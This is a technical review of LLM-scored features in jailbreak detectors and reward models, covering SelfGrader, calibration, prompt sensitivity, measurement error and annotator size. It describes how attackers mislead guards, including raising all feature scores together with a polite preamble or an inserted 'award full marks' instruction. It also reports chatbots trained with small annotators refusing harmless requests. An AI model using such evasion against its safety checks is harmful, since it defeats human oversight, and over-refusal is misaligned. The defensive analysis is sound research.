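The main tests used Llama-3-8B-Instruct as both the chatbot and its guard, against six families of attack. Zhang and colleagues define attack success as the share of attempts that get past both the guard and the chatbot's own refusals. Adding SelfGrader as the guard reduced attack success from 9.98 per cent to 0.11 per cent. Because the chatbot refused most attacks unaided, the share of jailbreaks that the guard let through is a better measure of the scores. SelfGrader let through 2.5 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GuardReasoner and 70 per cent for Llama Guard. Those two safety models write their verdicts, and in this comparison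 they also saw only the user's message. On MultiJail, which tests jailbreaks in several languages, SelfGrader let through almost 12 per cent. When attackers added instructions meant to mislead the guard, 5 per cent of the jailbreaks passed. Grading took 0.77 seconds per message.

Removing parts of the detector had very different effects on the two kinds of error.

| Version | Jailbreaks let through | Harmless prompts blocked |
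|---|---|---|
| Complete | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Without anchor examples | 70.3% | 0.7% |
| Without the benignness prompt | 1.2% | 29.3% |
| Without the maliciousness prompt | 48.5% | 0.2% |

In each case one error rate rose steeply while the other fell. A general upward or downward shift of the scores would have this effect at a fixed threshold, so a new threshold might have recovered part of the loss. The number of steps on the scale mattered little by comparison. With only the tokens 0 and 1, the detector let through 11.1 per cent of jailbreaks, and lengthening the scale from 101 to 1,000 steps only reduced the figure from 2.5 to 2.2 per cent. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, expected values gained nothing when the scale grew from 9 to 99 steps, since the probabilities already supply the gradations that a longer scale would add.

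Zhang and colleagues also prove that, with enough suitable anchors, the score stays within a certain distance of the ideal grade. But that distance includes the model's approximation error multiplied by 100, the length of the scale, so an error of 0.1 would allow scores to be ten points off. The experiments are better evidence, because the theorem doesn't give the size of the error for a given model. They use a single score with a fixed threshold, so for a multi-feature system they show only that number tokens hold a usable signal.

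### When a provider returns only text

SelfGrader requires access to the annotator's logits. If a company rents its annotator from a provider that hides token probabilities, the company can't compute P(yes), P(yes) − P(no) or an expected value. It can't attach a regression head either, because that requires the model's internal vectors. If the provider reveals probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, the company can still compute an expected value over those tokens, and the error is small when they have nearly all the probability.

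Otherwise the company can ask the same question repeatedly, with random sampling switched on, and average the answers:

s̄ = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

As n grows, the average approaches the expected value, but slowly. The ratings of message A have a standard deviation of 0.57, so an average of ten has a standard error of 0.57/√10, or 0.18. Reducing it to 0.05 takes about 130 calls. Taking a majority vote instead of an average loses the difference between A and B, since with enough samples both get a 2 again. Sampling does have one advantage over a single reading of the probabilities when the annotator reasons before it answers. Each call can follow a different line of reasoning, and the average includes the different ratings that result.

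Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't remove an error that every answer shares. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou et al., 2025) uses a majority vote of three to produce reference scores with GPT-4.1, and lists voting and averaging as remedies for biased scoring that still need testing.

Another option is a hosted decision model, which returns probabilities. Subramanian describes the three types of question that such models accept: yes or no, a choice among named options, and a rating on an ordered scale. One request can contain many questions about the same text, so a single request could cover all four clinical features. A decision model reads the question along with the text, whereas a regression head is trained to answer one fixed question. The two can otherwise be similar. For example, Laya, the decision model used in *Confidence scores for gated automation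 of large language models*, is built on an encoder called ModernBERT-large.

*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes three ways of making these models and traces each to existing systems. The first trains a model directly with a proper scoring rule, a penalty that is lowest on average when the stated probability is the true one. One such rule is the squared error (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. If the answer is yes in 70 per cent of cases, the average penalty is 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², which is smallest at p = 0.7. The second reads the probabilities of option letters from an ordinary language model and adds light fine-tuning. The third trains a model to immediately give the answer it would otherwise reach by reasoning.

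According to *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), a good decision model's probabilities should not depend on the order of the options or on the other questions in the request. The model should also be able to answer that no option applies, as with the "Irrelevant" answer above. Existing models meet these standards unevenly. When Subramanian swapped the order of two replies that a model had to compare, the strongest models changed 8 to 13 per cent of their verdicts, and the small Kev-4B changed 39 per cent. Probabilities can also vary when a request is repeated. Sending 50 identical requests twice changed the probabilities of one model, d1-ultra, by 0.04 on average and by up to 0.11, while another model returned exactly the same values.

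Developers can also ask a decision model about each criterion separately. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tests a format with one question for each of six criteria, such as helpfulness and accuracy, and averages the six probabilities. This is a feature-based system with equal weights, whereas a downstream classifier would learn the weights.

### Ranking, level and resolution

A score can be right in one respect and wrong in another. Suppose human raters give three messages averages of 1.2, 1.9 and 2.8. An annotator that returns 0.2, 0.9 and 1.8 ranks them correctly and preserves the distances between them, but its level is one point too low. An annotator that returns 1, 2 and 3 is close to the right level, but it would also give a 2 to a message averaging 2.3, so its resolution is too low to separate that message from the one averaging 1.9.

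For probabilities, having the right level is called calibration. Among messages to which a calibrated annotator assigns a 70 per cent chance of being a jailbreak, about 70 per cent are jailbreaks. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. It sorts the N predictions into bins, compares the average stated probability c in each bin with the observed share o, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number n of predictions in the bin:

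ECE = Σ (n/N) · |o − c|

The following invented example has 100 messages.

| Messages in bin | Average stated probability | Jailbreaks | Observed share | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.09. In tests by Subramanian, ECE ranged from 0.019 to 0.132 for decision models and from 0.038 to 0.087 for four commercial chatbots that wrote their probabilities as text. A low ECE doesn't make a model useful. There are 26 jailbreaks in the example, so a model that assigned 0.26 to every message would have an ECE of 0 but wouldn't distinguish jailbreaks from other messages.

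A downstream classifier mainly needs correct ranking and fine resolution. If an annotator's scores are all too high by the same amount c, logistic regression absorbs the error in its constant:

w(x + c) + b = wx + (b + wc)

A linear classifier can correct for a stretched scale by changing the feature's weight, and decision trees can correct for any distortion that keeps the scores in order. But when an annotator gives two examples the same score, no classifier can recover the difference between them from that score. An annotator with a poor expected calibration error (ECE) but many distinct scores can therefore provide a more useful feature than a well-calibrated one that uses only three values.

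The level must stay constant after fitting, though, and a classifier can't correct a shift that affects only some messages, such as those with spelling mistakes. The level matters directly for handwritten rules, like those of the clinical platform's supervising agent, and for fixed thresholds, like SelfGrader's.

### How the wording of the request moves the scores

The prompt can change the level of a model's scores. Li, Dou and colleagues began their study after they added one example of a 4-point reply to a prompt for grading a financial advice assistant, and the scores of unrelated replies changed. They then tested five models that grade replies from 1 to 5 on the same replies, changing only how the prompt presented the scale. Some versions listed the descriptions of the five scores from 5 down to 1 or in random order. Others replaced the digits with letters or Roman numerals, or included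 a reference answer with its score.

The table gives the percentage of written scores that changed on BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 replies with human ratings.

| Model | Descending order | Random order | Letters | Roman numerals | Reference answer worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24 | 23 | 18 | 17 | 46 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24 | 31 | 20 | 20 | 39 |
| Qwen3-32B | 29 | 26 | 25 | 29 | 38 |
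| Qwen3-8B | 46 | 35 | 31 | 33 | 36 |
| Mistral-Small (24B) | 31 | 28 | 25 | 22 | 35 |

The two Qwen models come from the same family, so they offer the best comparison of size. Across the study's four datasets, there are 16 comparisons in which only the order or the labels changed. The larger model changed fewer scores than the smaller one in 13 of them, more in two, and the same number in one. However, it still changed about a quarter or more of its scores each time. In one dataset, using Roman numerals changed 52 per cent of its scores and 40 per cent of the smaller model's.

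Li, Dou and colleagues describe nearly half of Qwen3-8B's scores as corrupted by the descending order. That seems too strong, because the model's rank correlation with the human ratings (1 means the same order, 0 no relation) rose slightly, from 0.509 to 0.522. GPT-4o's rose from 0.567 to 0.584. Many scores changed without making the ranking worse. But the same change did worsen the ranking on Vicuna Bench, a set of 320 replies with GPT-4.1's scores as the reference, where Qwen3-8B's correlation fell from 0.66 to 0.55.

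Some of the instability probably comes from using written scores. If a model assigns a probability of 0.49 to a score of 3 and 0.48 to a score of 4, a small change in the prompt can raise the written score by a full point while barely changing the expected value. The study tested only written scores, so it doesn't show how much steadier expected values would be.

Reference answers had the strongest effect. When the prompt included an answer worth between 1 and 4 points, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models tended to give other replies a similar score. A reference answer worth 5 brought scores closer to the human ratings without pulling them toward 5, so many of the changes in the last column of the table are corrections. Messages to a chatbot have no perfect version to use as a reference, but graded examples like SelfGrader's anchors serve a similar purpose, and a set drawn mostly from the middle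 of the scale might pull scores toward the middle.

As a remedy, Li, Dou and colleagues suggest unconventional formats, such as listing the scores from 5 down to 1 or using letters. Their results don't support one format for every model. Roman numerals mostly helped GPT-4o and mostly hurt DeepSeek-V3 and the Qwen models. The researchers advise against listing the scores in random order, yet on BiGGen Bench it gave GPT-4o a higher correlation with the human ratings than any other order or set of labels. A team has to test formats on its own annotator and then keep the chosen prompt fixed. If it later rewords the scale or adds an example, it should score the training messages again and refit the classifier, as it would after replacing the model.

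## How errors in the scores reach the downstream classifier

An annotator's professionalism scores can be slightly too high on some messages and slightly too low on others, off by the same amount on every message, or wrong only on jokes. Even when these errors have the same average size, they can harm the downstream classifier's decisions to very different degrees. Whether a larger annotator improves those decisions therefore depends on which errors it removes.

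### The price of random noise

Suppose a detector uses a single score that tends to be higher for jailbreaks than for harmless messages. Within each class the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σx, and the averages of the two classes lie d′ standard deviations apart. The probability that a random jailbreak outscores a random harmless message is then

AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. The √2 enters because the comparison involves two messages, each with its own variation.

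Now let the annotator add an independent random error with variance σu² to every score. The two averages stay where they are, but the scores in each class spread out, and the separation falls to

d′ / √(1 + σu²/σx²)

For a feature with d′ = 2, the formulas give these values.

| Noise variance as a share of within-class variance | Separation | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 1.63 | 0.88 |
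| 1 | 1.41 | 0.84 |

An annotator that halves the noise variance from 1 to 0.5 recovers a little less than half of the lost AUC.

Medical researchers use the same relation in reverse, to estimate how well a biomarker would perform if laboratories could measure it perfectly. Rosner, Tworoger and Qiu (2015), in *Correcting AUC for Measurement Error*, extended it to scores that don't follow a bell curve. They applied it to a urine marker of painkiller use as a sign of poor kidney function in 1,209 Swiss women. Only about half to two thirds of the variation in the marker was stable from one measurement to the next, yet the correction raised the AUC only from 0.589 to 0.618. A feature that is nearly unrelated to the decision gains little from better measurement, so scoring it with a larger annotator would also help little.

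Rosner and colleagues estimated the noise by comparing repeated measurements of the same women. With a language model this method would underestimate the error, because repeated answers can share the same mistake.

### Noise and the classifier's weights

Statisticians call an error that is independent of the true value classical measurement error. In a simple linear regression, as *Measurement error in time-series analysis* explains, it shrinks the slope by the reliability ratio:

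ρ = variance of the true values / variance of the observed values

If noise doubles the variance of a feature score, ρ is 0.5 and the slope is half as steep. *Testing gene–environment interactions in the presence of confounders and mismeasured environmental exposures* also uses ρ to correct coefficients in logistic regression, where the correction is only approximate. The approximation works if either the outcome is rare and the true values are normally distributed, or the observed value leaves little uncertainty about the true one.

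An annotator trained to minimise squared error, like the clinical platform's encoders, makes a different kind of error. It scores unclear messages near the average rating, so its predictions vary less than the true ratings and are too high for low ratings and too low for high ones. *Measuring human capital with social media data and machine learning*, which estimates education levels from Twitter data, reports this pattern and calls it typical of machine learning. If the annotator's predictions are the best possible, the remaining error is unrelated to the predicted score, so a linear regression on that score has the correct slope.

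Errors in the scores can still lower the AUC after the slope has been corrected. For example, if a noisy score has a reliability ratio of 0.5 and the true scores and errors are normally distributed, halving each score's distance from the average gives the least-squares prediction of the true score and returns the slope to its original value. But the messages stay in the same order, so the AUC is as low as before.

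A classifier should usually give a noisy score less weight, because the score is less reliable. Problems arise when the scores used to fit the classifier and the scores it receives in live use have different amounts of noise. Suppose, for example, that noise-free scores average −1 for harmless messages and +1 for jailbreaks, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and that both classes are equally common. The best logistic regression is then z = 2x, where x is the score and z is the log-odds that the message is a jailbreak. If the scores also contain noise with variance equal to the within-class variance, the best regression is z = x. The operator blocks a message if the classifier gives it at least a 90 per cent probability of being a jailbreak, which means z must be at least 2.2.

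| Scores used for fitting | Scores in live use | Blocks scores above | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | Noisy | 2.2 | 20% | 1.2% |
| Noise-free | Noise-free | 1.1 | 46% | 1.8% |
| Noise-free | Noisy | 1.1 | 47% | 6.9% |
| Noisy | Noise-free | 2.2 | 12% | 0.1% |

A classifier fitted to noise-free scores is overconfident when it receives noisy ones. It gives a message with a score of 1.1 a 90 per cent probability of being harmful, although the true probability is 75 per cent. It also blocks almost six times as many harmless messages as a classifier fitted to noisy scores.

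### Out-of-fold scores

A developer creates this overconfidence by fitting the classifier to human ratings and then running it on predicted scores. The problem is harder to notice when the developer trains the annotator and the classifier on the same messages, as Nguyen and colleagues did for their detector. The annotator's scores are more accurate on those messages than on new ones, so the classifier learns to rely on the scores more than their accuracy on new messages justifies.

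Out-of-fold scoring avoids this. The developer divides the training conversations into, say, five parts, trains the annotator on four of them and uses it to score the fifth. After five rounds, every training message has a score from an annotator that was not trained on its rating. The developer trains the classifier on these scores, then trains a final annotator on all the conversations for live use. All messages from a conversation have to stay in the same part, as in the clinical study's test split.

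The procedure multiplies the compute needed for training, which is manageable for encoders with a few hundred million parameters. A chatbot that scores messages from written instructions usually doesn't need it, because the chatbot wasn't trained on the ratings. But if the developer took the prompt's examples from the training messages or adjusted its wording to fit them, the scores for those messages may again be more accurate than the scores for new ones.

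### Why a better annotator can look worse

Replacing an annotator can create the opposite mismatch. In the invented example, a perfect annotator combined with a classifier fitted to noisy scores catches 12 per cent of jailbreaks, fewer than the noisy annotator it replaced. Refitting the classifier raises this to 46 per cent. A team that tested a larger annotator without refitting the classifier could wrongly conclude that the larger model was worse.

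The same problem arises in medicine when a hospital measures a predictor with a different protocol or a different manufacturer's test from the one used to develop the prediction model. In *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) examined such differences mathematically and in simulations, and warned that they can weaken a model's performance on new patients.

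Changing the annotator also requires a new threshold, even if the new annotator ranks messages as well as the old one. Fosgate (2006), in *Non-differential measurement error does not always bias diagnostic likelihood ratios*, added simulated errors to the readings of a blood test for brucellosis in cattle and water buffalo. Random errors with a standard deviation of 0.12 lowered the AUC from 0.973 to 0.959, and errors twice as large lowered it to 0.933. Combining the smaller errors with a constant shift of 0.1 in either direction left the AUC at 0.959 but changed the results at a fixed cut-off. Of 656 uninfected animals, typically 9 had a result of 0.50 or more without the shift, 6 after a shift in one direction, and 13 after a shift in the other.

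Refitting the classifier corrects for a constant shift in the scores, as the previous section showed for logistic regression. If the annotator was trained by least squares, the classifier's weights may also need little change. But more accurate predictions vary more around the average, so a different share of messages crosses any fixed threshold. In every case the team should refit the classifier and then choose the threshold on labelled messages that it did not use to train either model.

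### Errors that follow the group or the topic

Refitting doesn't remove an error that affects only some messages. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) works through a simple case in which a language model's answers replace people's answers in two equal-sized groups. The model's answers are too high by δ/2 for one group and too low by δ/2 for the other. The average error is zero, so checking the overall level would not reveal a problem, but the estimated difference between the groups is off by δ.

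In a jailbreak detector, an annotator might score native speakers 0.25 points too high on professionalism and everyone else 0.25 points too low. If the classifier's weight for professionalism is −1.2, a native speaker and a non-native speaker who behave equally well differ in z by 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. Near the boundary, the native speaker gets a jailbreak probability of 43 per cent and the other student 57 per cent. The classifier has one constant for all messages, so it can't correct both errors. An additional feature that records whether a student is a native speaker could correct them, but the operator may not have this information, and judging students by their native language would be hard to defend. An error tied to a medical topic is easier to correct, because the topic is visible in the text.

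Epidemiologists call an error "differential" if its size or direction depends on the outcome, which here is whether the message is a jailbreak. Such an error can even help the classifier. For example, if an annotator gives jailbreaks lower professionalism scores than human raters would, the gap between the scores of jailbreaks and other messages widens. This helps only as long as the annotator makes the same error on new jailbreaks.

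Kotte regards systematic distortion, more than lower accuracy, as the main risk of using language models as annotators in social science. Larger models might have weaker, stronger or differently shaped biases than the 7-billion-parameter models in that audit. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends combining an ensemble of annotations, which leaves a smaller error that is closer to classical measurement error and easier to correct, unless all the annotations share a bias.

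### When all the scores move together

Using several features protects a classifier against random errors only if the errors are independent. Suppose a system adds up four scores, each with a within-class variance of 1 and a gap of 1 between the class averages. Without annotator error, the sum has a class gap of 4 and a variance of 4, so d′ is 4/√4 = 2 and the AUC is 0.92. Adding an independent error with a variance of 1 to each score raises the variance of the sum to 8 and lowers the AUC to 0.84. But if the annotator makes the same error in all four scores, the sum contains four times that error, which has a variance of 16. The total variance is then 20, d′ falls to 4/√20 = 0.89, and the AUC falls to 0.74. Each score is equally noisy in both cases, so checking each feature separately would not reveal the difference.

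Deliberate shifts exploit the same weakness. Consider a classifier with these invented weights for professionalism (P), medical relevance (M), ethical behaviour (E) and contextual distraction (D), where higher scores are better on every scale:

z = 8 − 1.2P − 1.0M − 0.4E − 0.6D

| Change to the scores | P, M, E, D | z | Jailbreak probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5, 1.5, 4, 2 | 1.9 | 0.87 |
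| D raised to its maximum | 1.5, 1.5, 4, 4 | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| P raised to its maximum | 3, 1.5, 4, 2 | 0.1 | 0.52 |
| All raised by 0.75 | 2.25, 2.25, 4.75, 2.75 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| All raised to their maxima | 3, 3, 5, 4 | −3.0 | 0.05 |

With a threshold of 50 per cent, an attacker can't get this message through by maximising any one score, but can by raising all four scores by three quarters of a point. Raising medical relevance alone gives 0.60, and raising ethical behaviour alone gives 0.82. The attacker can raise all four without knowing the weights, by making the message look better overall.

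This matters because one annotator usually produces all the scores from the same text. A polite medical preamble could raise the professionalism and relevance scores together, and a successful instruction to award full marks would raise every score. Separate calls for each feature, or separately trained encoders like the clinical detector's, may make the errors less alike, but each call or encoder still receives the inserted text. How often such text succeeds varies with the annotator and the attack, but when it does succeed, having more features offers little protection.

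### Wrong conclusions from model-written labels

The largest test of how annotation errors affect later analysis comes from social science. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 annotation tasks from published studies with 18 models and at least five prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. "Hacking" here means choosing a model or prompt that leads to a wrong statistical conclusion, whether intentionally or not.

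They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour manifestos. For each hypothesis, they ran one logistic regression with human labels and another with a model's labels, and checked whether both led to the same conclusion at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A model's labels could show a difference that the human labels didn't, miss one that they did show, or reverse its direction. The overall risk is the average of two error rates, one for hypotheses where the human labels showed a difference and one for hypotheses where they didn't.

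| Annotator | Overall risk | False difference | Missed difference | Reversed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50% | 26% | 59% | 16% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42% | 31% | 44% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 29% | 37% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 32% | 26% | 32% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35% | 30% | 34% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32% | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 32% | 27% | 32% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 26% | 32% | 4% |
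| Random labels | 53% | 8% | 93% | 4% |

Larger models led to fewer wrong conclusions, but the benefit shrank with size. Going from 1 to 8 billion parameters lowered the Llama models' risk of a wrong conclusion by almost 14 percentage points, and going from 8 to 70 billion lowered it by 5. Qwen2.5-72B did no better than the 32-billion version. Nearly all the improvement came from larger models missing or reversing fewer real differences. The 70-billion Llama model found differences that didn't exist as often as the 1-billion one.

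Random errors mostly hide differences between groups. If 30 per cent of the texts in one group and 20 per cent in the other truly belong to a category, and the annotator mislabels a random tenth of all texts, the observed shares are 34 and 26 per cent, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8. Errors usually have to depend on the group to create a difference where none exists. Suppose the true share is 20 per cent in both groups and the annotator correctly labels nine tenths of these texts. If it also mislabels 10 per cent of the other texts in one group and 15 per cent in the other, the observed shares are 26 and 30 per cent. With 2,000 texts in each group, that gap is statistically significant. A false-difference rate of about 26 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for random labels, therefore suggests that even the large models made errors that depended on the content of the texts. For several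 models and tasks, Baumann and colleagues also found that a model's errors did more damage than random errors at the same F1.

High accuracy did not guarantee a correct conclusion. In one task, some combinations of model and prompt reached a weighted F1 (an average over the classes) of 93 per cent but still had a 50 per cent risk of a wrong conclusion. Risk was highest near the significance threshold, where the rate of false differences approached 70 per cent. Risk was not significantly related to how well the human annotators agreed. Task, accuracy, prompt and distance to the threshold together explained only 15 per cent of the variation in errors.

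The study probably somewhat understates the quality of model labels, because it treats the human labels as free of error. Close to the threshold, a second set of human labels would sometimes reverse the conclusion too. But the researchers also removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, which should have made the tasks easier for the models. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

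The results apply only partly to safety classifiers. The regressions use the model's label as the outcome and concern differences between groups, whereas a safety classifier uses feature scores as inputs to decide about individual messages. The evidence that annotation errors depend on content still applies, as does the evidence that a larger model reduces these errors without making them random.

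The errors also depend on the particular model. By choosing among the 18 models and the prompts, Baumann and colleagues could produce a false difference for 94 per cent of the hypotheses where no real difference existed. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers fix their analysis in advance and run it on a model released afterwards. In a test, six of seven set-ups that had produced false results with one model did not do so with the next eligible model. Likewise, a classifier that has adapted to one annotator's particular errors will receive different errors from that annotator's successor.

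### Correcting the labels with a human sample

Researchers can correct for annotation errors if people label a random sample of the texts. For each text, the correction starts from the annotator's prediction g and adjusts it where a human label Y exists:

corrected value = g + (S/π)(Y − g)

S is 1 for texts in the sample and 0 for the rest, and π is the probability of being sampled. Suppose the annotator gives a harmless message, which people would label 0, a jailbreak probability of 0.8, and people label one message in ten. If the message isn't in the sample, its value remains 0.8. If it is, the value becomes 0.8 + 10 × (0 − 0.8) = −7.2. Over many samples, the average is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−7.2) = 0, which is the human label. The correction therefore removes even systematic bias from an estimate, but it adds random variation, and it adds more when the annotator is less accurate.

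Baumann and colleagues tested two methods of this kind, design-based supervised learning and confidence-driven inference. Both greatly reduced false differences, and the second brought their rate down to the intended 5 per cent with as few as 100 human labels. But the corrected analyses missed far more real differences, raising the share missed by up to 60 percentage points. On average, using 1,000 human labels and no model labels gave the lowest overall risk, about 20 per cent.

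Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, reached a more favourable result. They used two newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, and one that Baumann and colleagues had also tested, Qwen3-32B. The models annotated news sentences, online comments and reports of protests. Wang and Li measured error as the distance between the estimated group differences and those in the full set of human labels. One version of the correction fits a small linear model that predicts the human label from the annotator's output, using out-of-fold predictions. With the annotator's probabilities as input, this version had a lower error than the same number of human labels alone in all nine combinations of annotator and dataset. The two studies' results are compatible because they use different measures, and an estimate can move closer to the truth and still fall on the wrong side of a significance threshold.

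The small linear model, which resembles a downstream classifier, had a lower error with probabilities than with the annotator's most likely category in all nine combinations, but only by 0.6 to 4.1 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the lowest error on every dataset after this correction, though Qwen3-32B's error was only 3 to 8 per cent higher. On the protest reports, correction increased the error for all three annotators, because the bias in their uncorrected probabilities was smaller than the random variation that the correction added.

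These methods correct averages and group differences, but not the verdict on a single message, for which a corrected value of −7.2 would be meaningless. A team that runs a detector can use a human-labelled sample to refit the classifier, reset the threshold and compare error rates between groups and topics. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* suggests that experts label 5 to 10 per cent of the texts, which would be 115 to 230 messages on the clinical platform. That sample could reveal a large shift in the scores, but at the test set's jailbreak rate it would contain only about 25 to 50 jailbreaks, too few to measure a small change in the detector's miss rate.

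## Whether a larger annotator scores more accurately

The closest thing to a direct test is a 2024 study by Mu and colleagues, who built part of a chatbot's training reward from feature scores. They gave annotators of four sizes the same 21 propositions, which are true-or-false statements about a chatbot's reply, such as that it contains a short apology, criticises the user's values, or contains disallowed content. The annotators answered yes or no to each proposition, and the researchers compared the answers with their own hand labels for 518 replies.

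| Annotator | Training compute, relative to the largest | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| XSmall | 0.001% | 43.8% |
| Small | 0.1% | 68.1% |
| Medium | 0.5% | 74.8% |
| Large (about the size of GPT-4) | 100% | 93.6% |

Each tenfold increase in compute between sizes added roughly 8 to 12 points. Going from Medium to Large removed three quarters of the remaining errors.

The smallest annotator did worse than a coin toss, which suggests that its answers had little to do with the replies. For 13 of the 21 propositions, its accuracy and the Small annotator's add up to almost exactly 100 per cent, as they would if one always answered yes and the other always answered no. On threatening language, the four annotators scored 2.9, 97.6, 97.7 and 99.6 per cent. Few replies contain threats, so an annotator that always answered no would probably score about 97.6 per cent. The difference between 97.6 and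 99.6 per cent may therefore be the difference between finding no threats and finding most of them.

Accuracy did not rise with every increase in annotator size. When annotators judged whether a reply states that the chatbot can't comply, accuracy rose from 5.6 per cent for the smallest annotator to 94.4 for the next size up, fell to 29.1 for the Medium annotator and reached 98.3 for the largest. A team that had compared only the two middle sizes on this feature would have concluded that larger annotators are less accurate.

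Two aspects of the design probably favour the largest annotator. Mu and colleagues revised the wording of the questions by hand until the answers fitted the 518 labelled replies, and the Large model was their usual annotator, so the wording may suit it best. They had also prompted a Large model to write the replies with particular traits, which are likely to be more obvious than the rudeness or irrelevance in a real student's message. A jailbreak detector also uses short questions about one property of a text, but the accuracy figures don't carry over to it.

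### Why less accurate scores could still rank replies

Besides the probabilities for single propositions, the reward used five class features, which state how likely a reply is to fall into each of five classes, from ideal to disallowed. To compute them, the researchers multiplied the probabilities of the propositions that define each class and rescaled the results to sum to 1. They fitted the weights by minimising a hinge loss, which for a pair where reply a should rank above reply b is

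max(0, 1 + R(b) − R(a))

where R is the total reward.

A reward can rank two replies correctly even when the annotator misjudges a feature. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an annotator assigns a 0.30 probability of containing an apology to a reply that has one, and 0.05 to a reply that doesn't. The first answer counts as an error because it is below one half. But if the feature's weight is 4 and the replies are otherwise equal, their rewards differ by 4 × (0.30 − 0.05) = 1, and the hinge loss is zero.

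Mu and colleagues measured how often the fitted reward placed a flawed reply above the ideal one.

| Annotator | Requests to refuse firmly | Requests to decline with sympathy | Requests to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSmall | 5.2% | 23.2% | 32.7% |
| Small | 0.9% | 3.5% | 17.3% |
| Medium | 0.6% | 1.0% | 5.4% |
| Large | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

The Small annotator was wrong about almost a third of the propositions, but the reward using its scores misranked fewer than 1 per cent of the comparisons for requests that call for a firm refusal. An ideal refusal differs from a bad one in several features, so correct scores on some can make up for an error on another. The annotator's size mattered more for requests that the chatbot should answer. Ranking those replies depends on whether an answer is complete and accurate, and even the Large annotator scored that proposition least accurately, at 82.9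 per cent. The table may make the Large annotator look better than it is, because the researchers used their own rule-based scores to select the replies in the comparisons.

They then trained a Medium-sized chatbot with each annotator. As the annotator grew, the chatbot's safety stayed about constant and it refused fewer harmless requests. The style of its refusals was good with the smallest annotator, worse with the middle sizes and good again with the largest.

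The ranking errors explain the first two results better than the mean accuracy does. Even the XSmall annotator ranked most refusals correctly, and a chatbot that learns to refuse is safe even if it can't tell which requests it should refuse. To learn when to answer, the chatbot needs correct rankings for harmless requests, and accuracy on those improved the most with annotator size.

Mu and colleagues suggest that small annotators mainly rewarded refusing, so the chatbot learned to refuse well. They think middle-sized annotators taught it to refuse less often but couldn't judge style, and only the largest could do both. Accuracy on one proposition, whether a reply contains anything beyond a refusal, closely fits this account. It was 91.7 per cent for the smallest annotator, 8.2 and 10.1 for the middle two, and 88.8 for the largest. A firm refusal is ideal only if it contains nothing more,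 yet ranking errors for firm refusals fell steadily as annotator size increased. The weakness appeared only in training, where the chatbot could search for replies that scored well, so a test on a fixed set of replies would have missed it. A jailbreak detector faces similar pressure when users keep rewording a message until it passes.

For all three results, Mu and colleagues used a Large annotator to automatically grade the finished chatbots, so a chatbot trained with a Large annotator had the advantage of being graded by the same kind of model.

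### Current models and human ratings

In the most recent comparison, Subramanian tests 14 decision models against Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning, and GPT-5.6 with and without reasoning. All the models received the same rubric, and the four generative set-ups returned only a verdict and a probability. The eleven benchmarks mostly require a model to pick the best of two or more chatbot replies, so they test overall judgment more than the ability to score single features.

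JudgeBench has 350 pairs of replies in which one is objectively correct, and LLMBar has 419 pairs in which one follows the instruction better. This version of RewardBench 2 has 300 sets of four replies, one of which is best. MT-Bench records which reply people preferred in 313 pairs, excluding ties. HelpSteer2, in which people rated 300 single replies from 0 to 4, is the closest to feature scoring. Its column shows the rank correlation between the models' scores and the human ratings for helpfulness.

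| Annotator | JudgeBench | LLMBar | RewardBench 2 | MT-Bench | HelpSteer2 | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 70.1% | 74.2% | 76.2% | 82.6% | 0.44 | 0.056 | 0.160 |
| GPT-5.6 | 84.4% | 87.8% | 82.7% | 83.1% | 0.43 | 0.075 | 0.103 |
| GPT-5.6, reasoning | 93.1% | 89.6% | 87.8% | – | 0.43 | 0.038 | 0.068 |
| Opus 5.5, reasoning | 94.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% | – | 0.43 | 0.087 | 0.061 |

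Opus and Haiku are almost 25 points apart on JudgeBench but level on HelpSteer2. The decision models show a similar but smaller contrast. Their accuracy spans 18 points on JudgeBench (66.6 to 84.6 per cent) but only six on MT-Bench (80.2 to 86.3). Models that are much better at finding the correct answer are only slightly better, or no better, at predicting what people will prefer. Scores for professionalism or distraction are judged against human ratings, so HelpSteer2 and MT-Bench are better guides to them.

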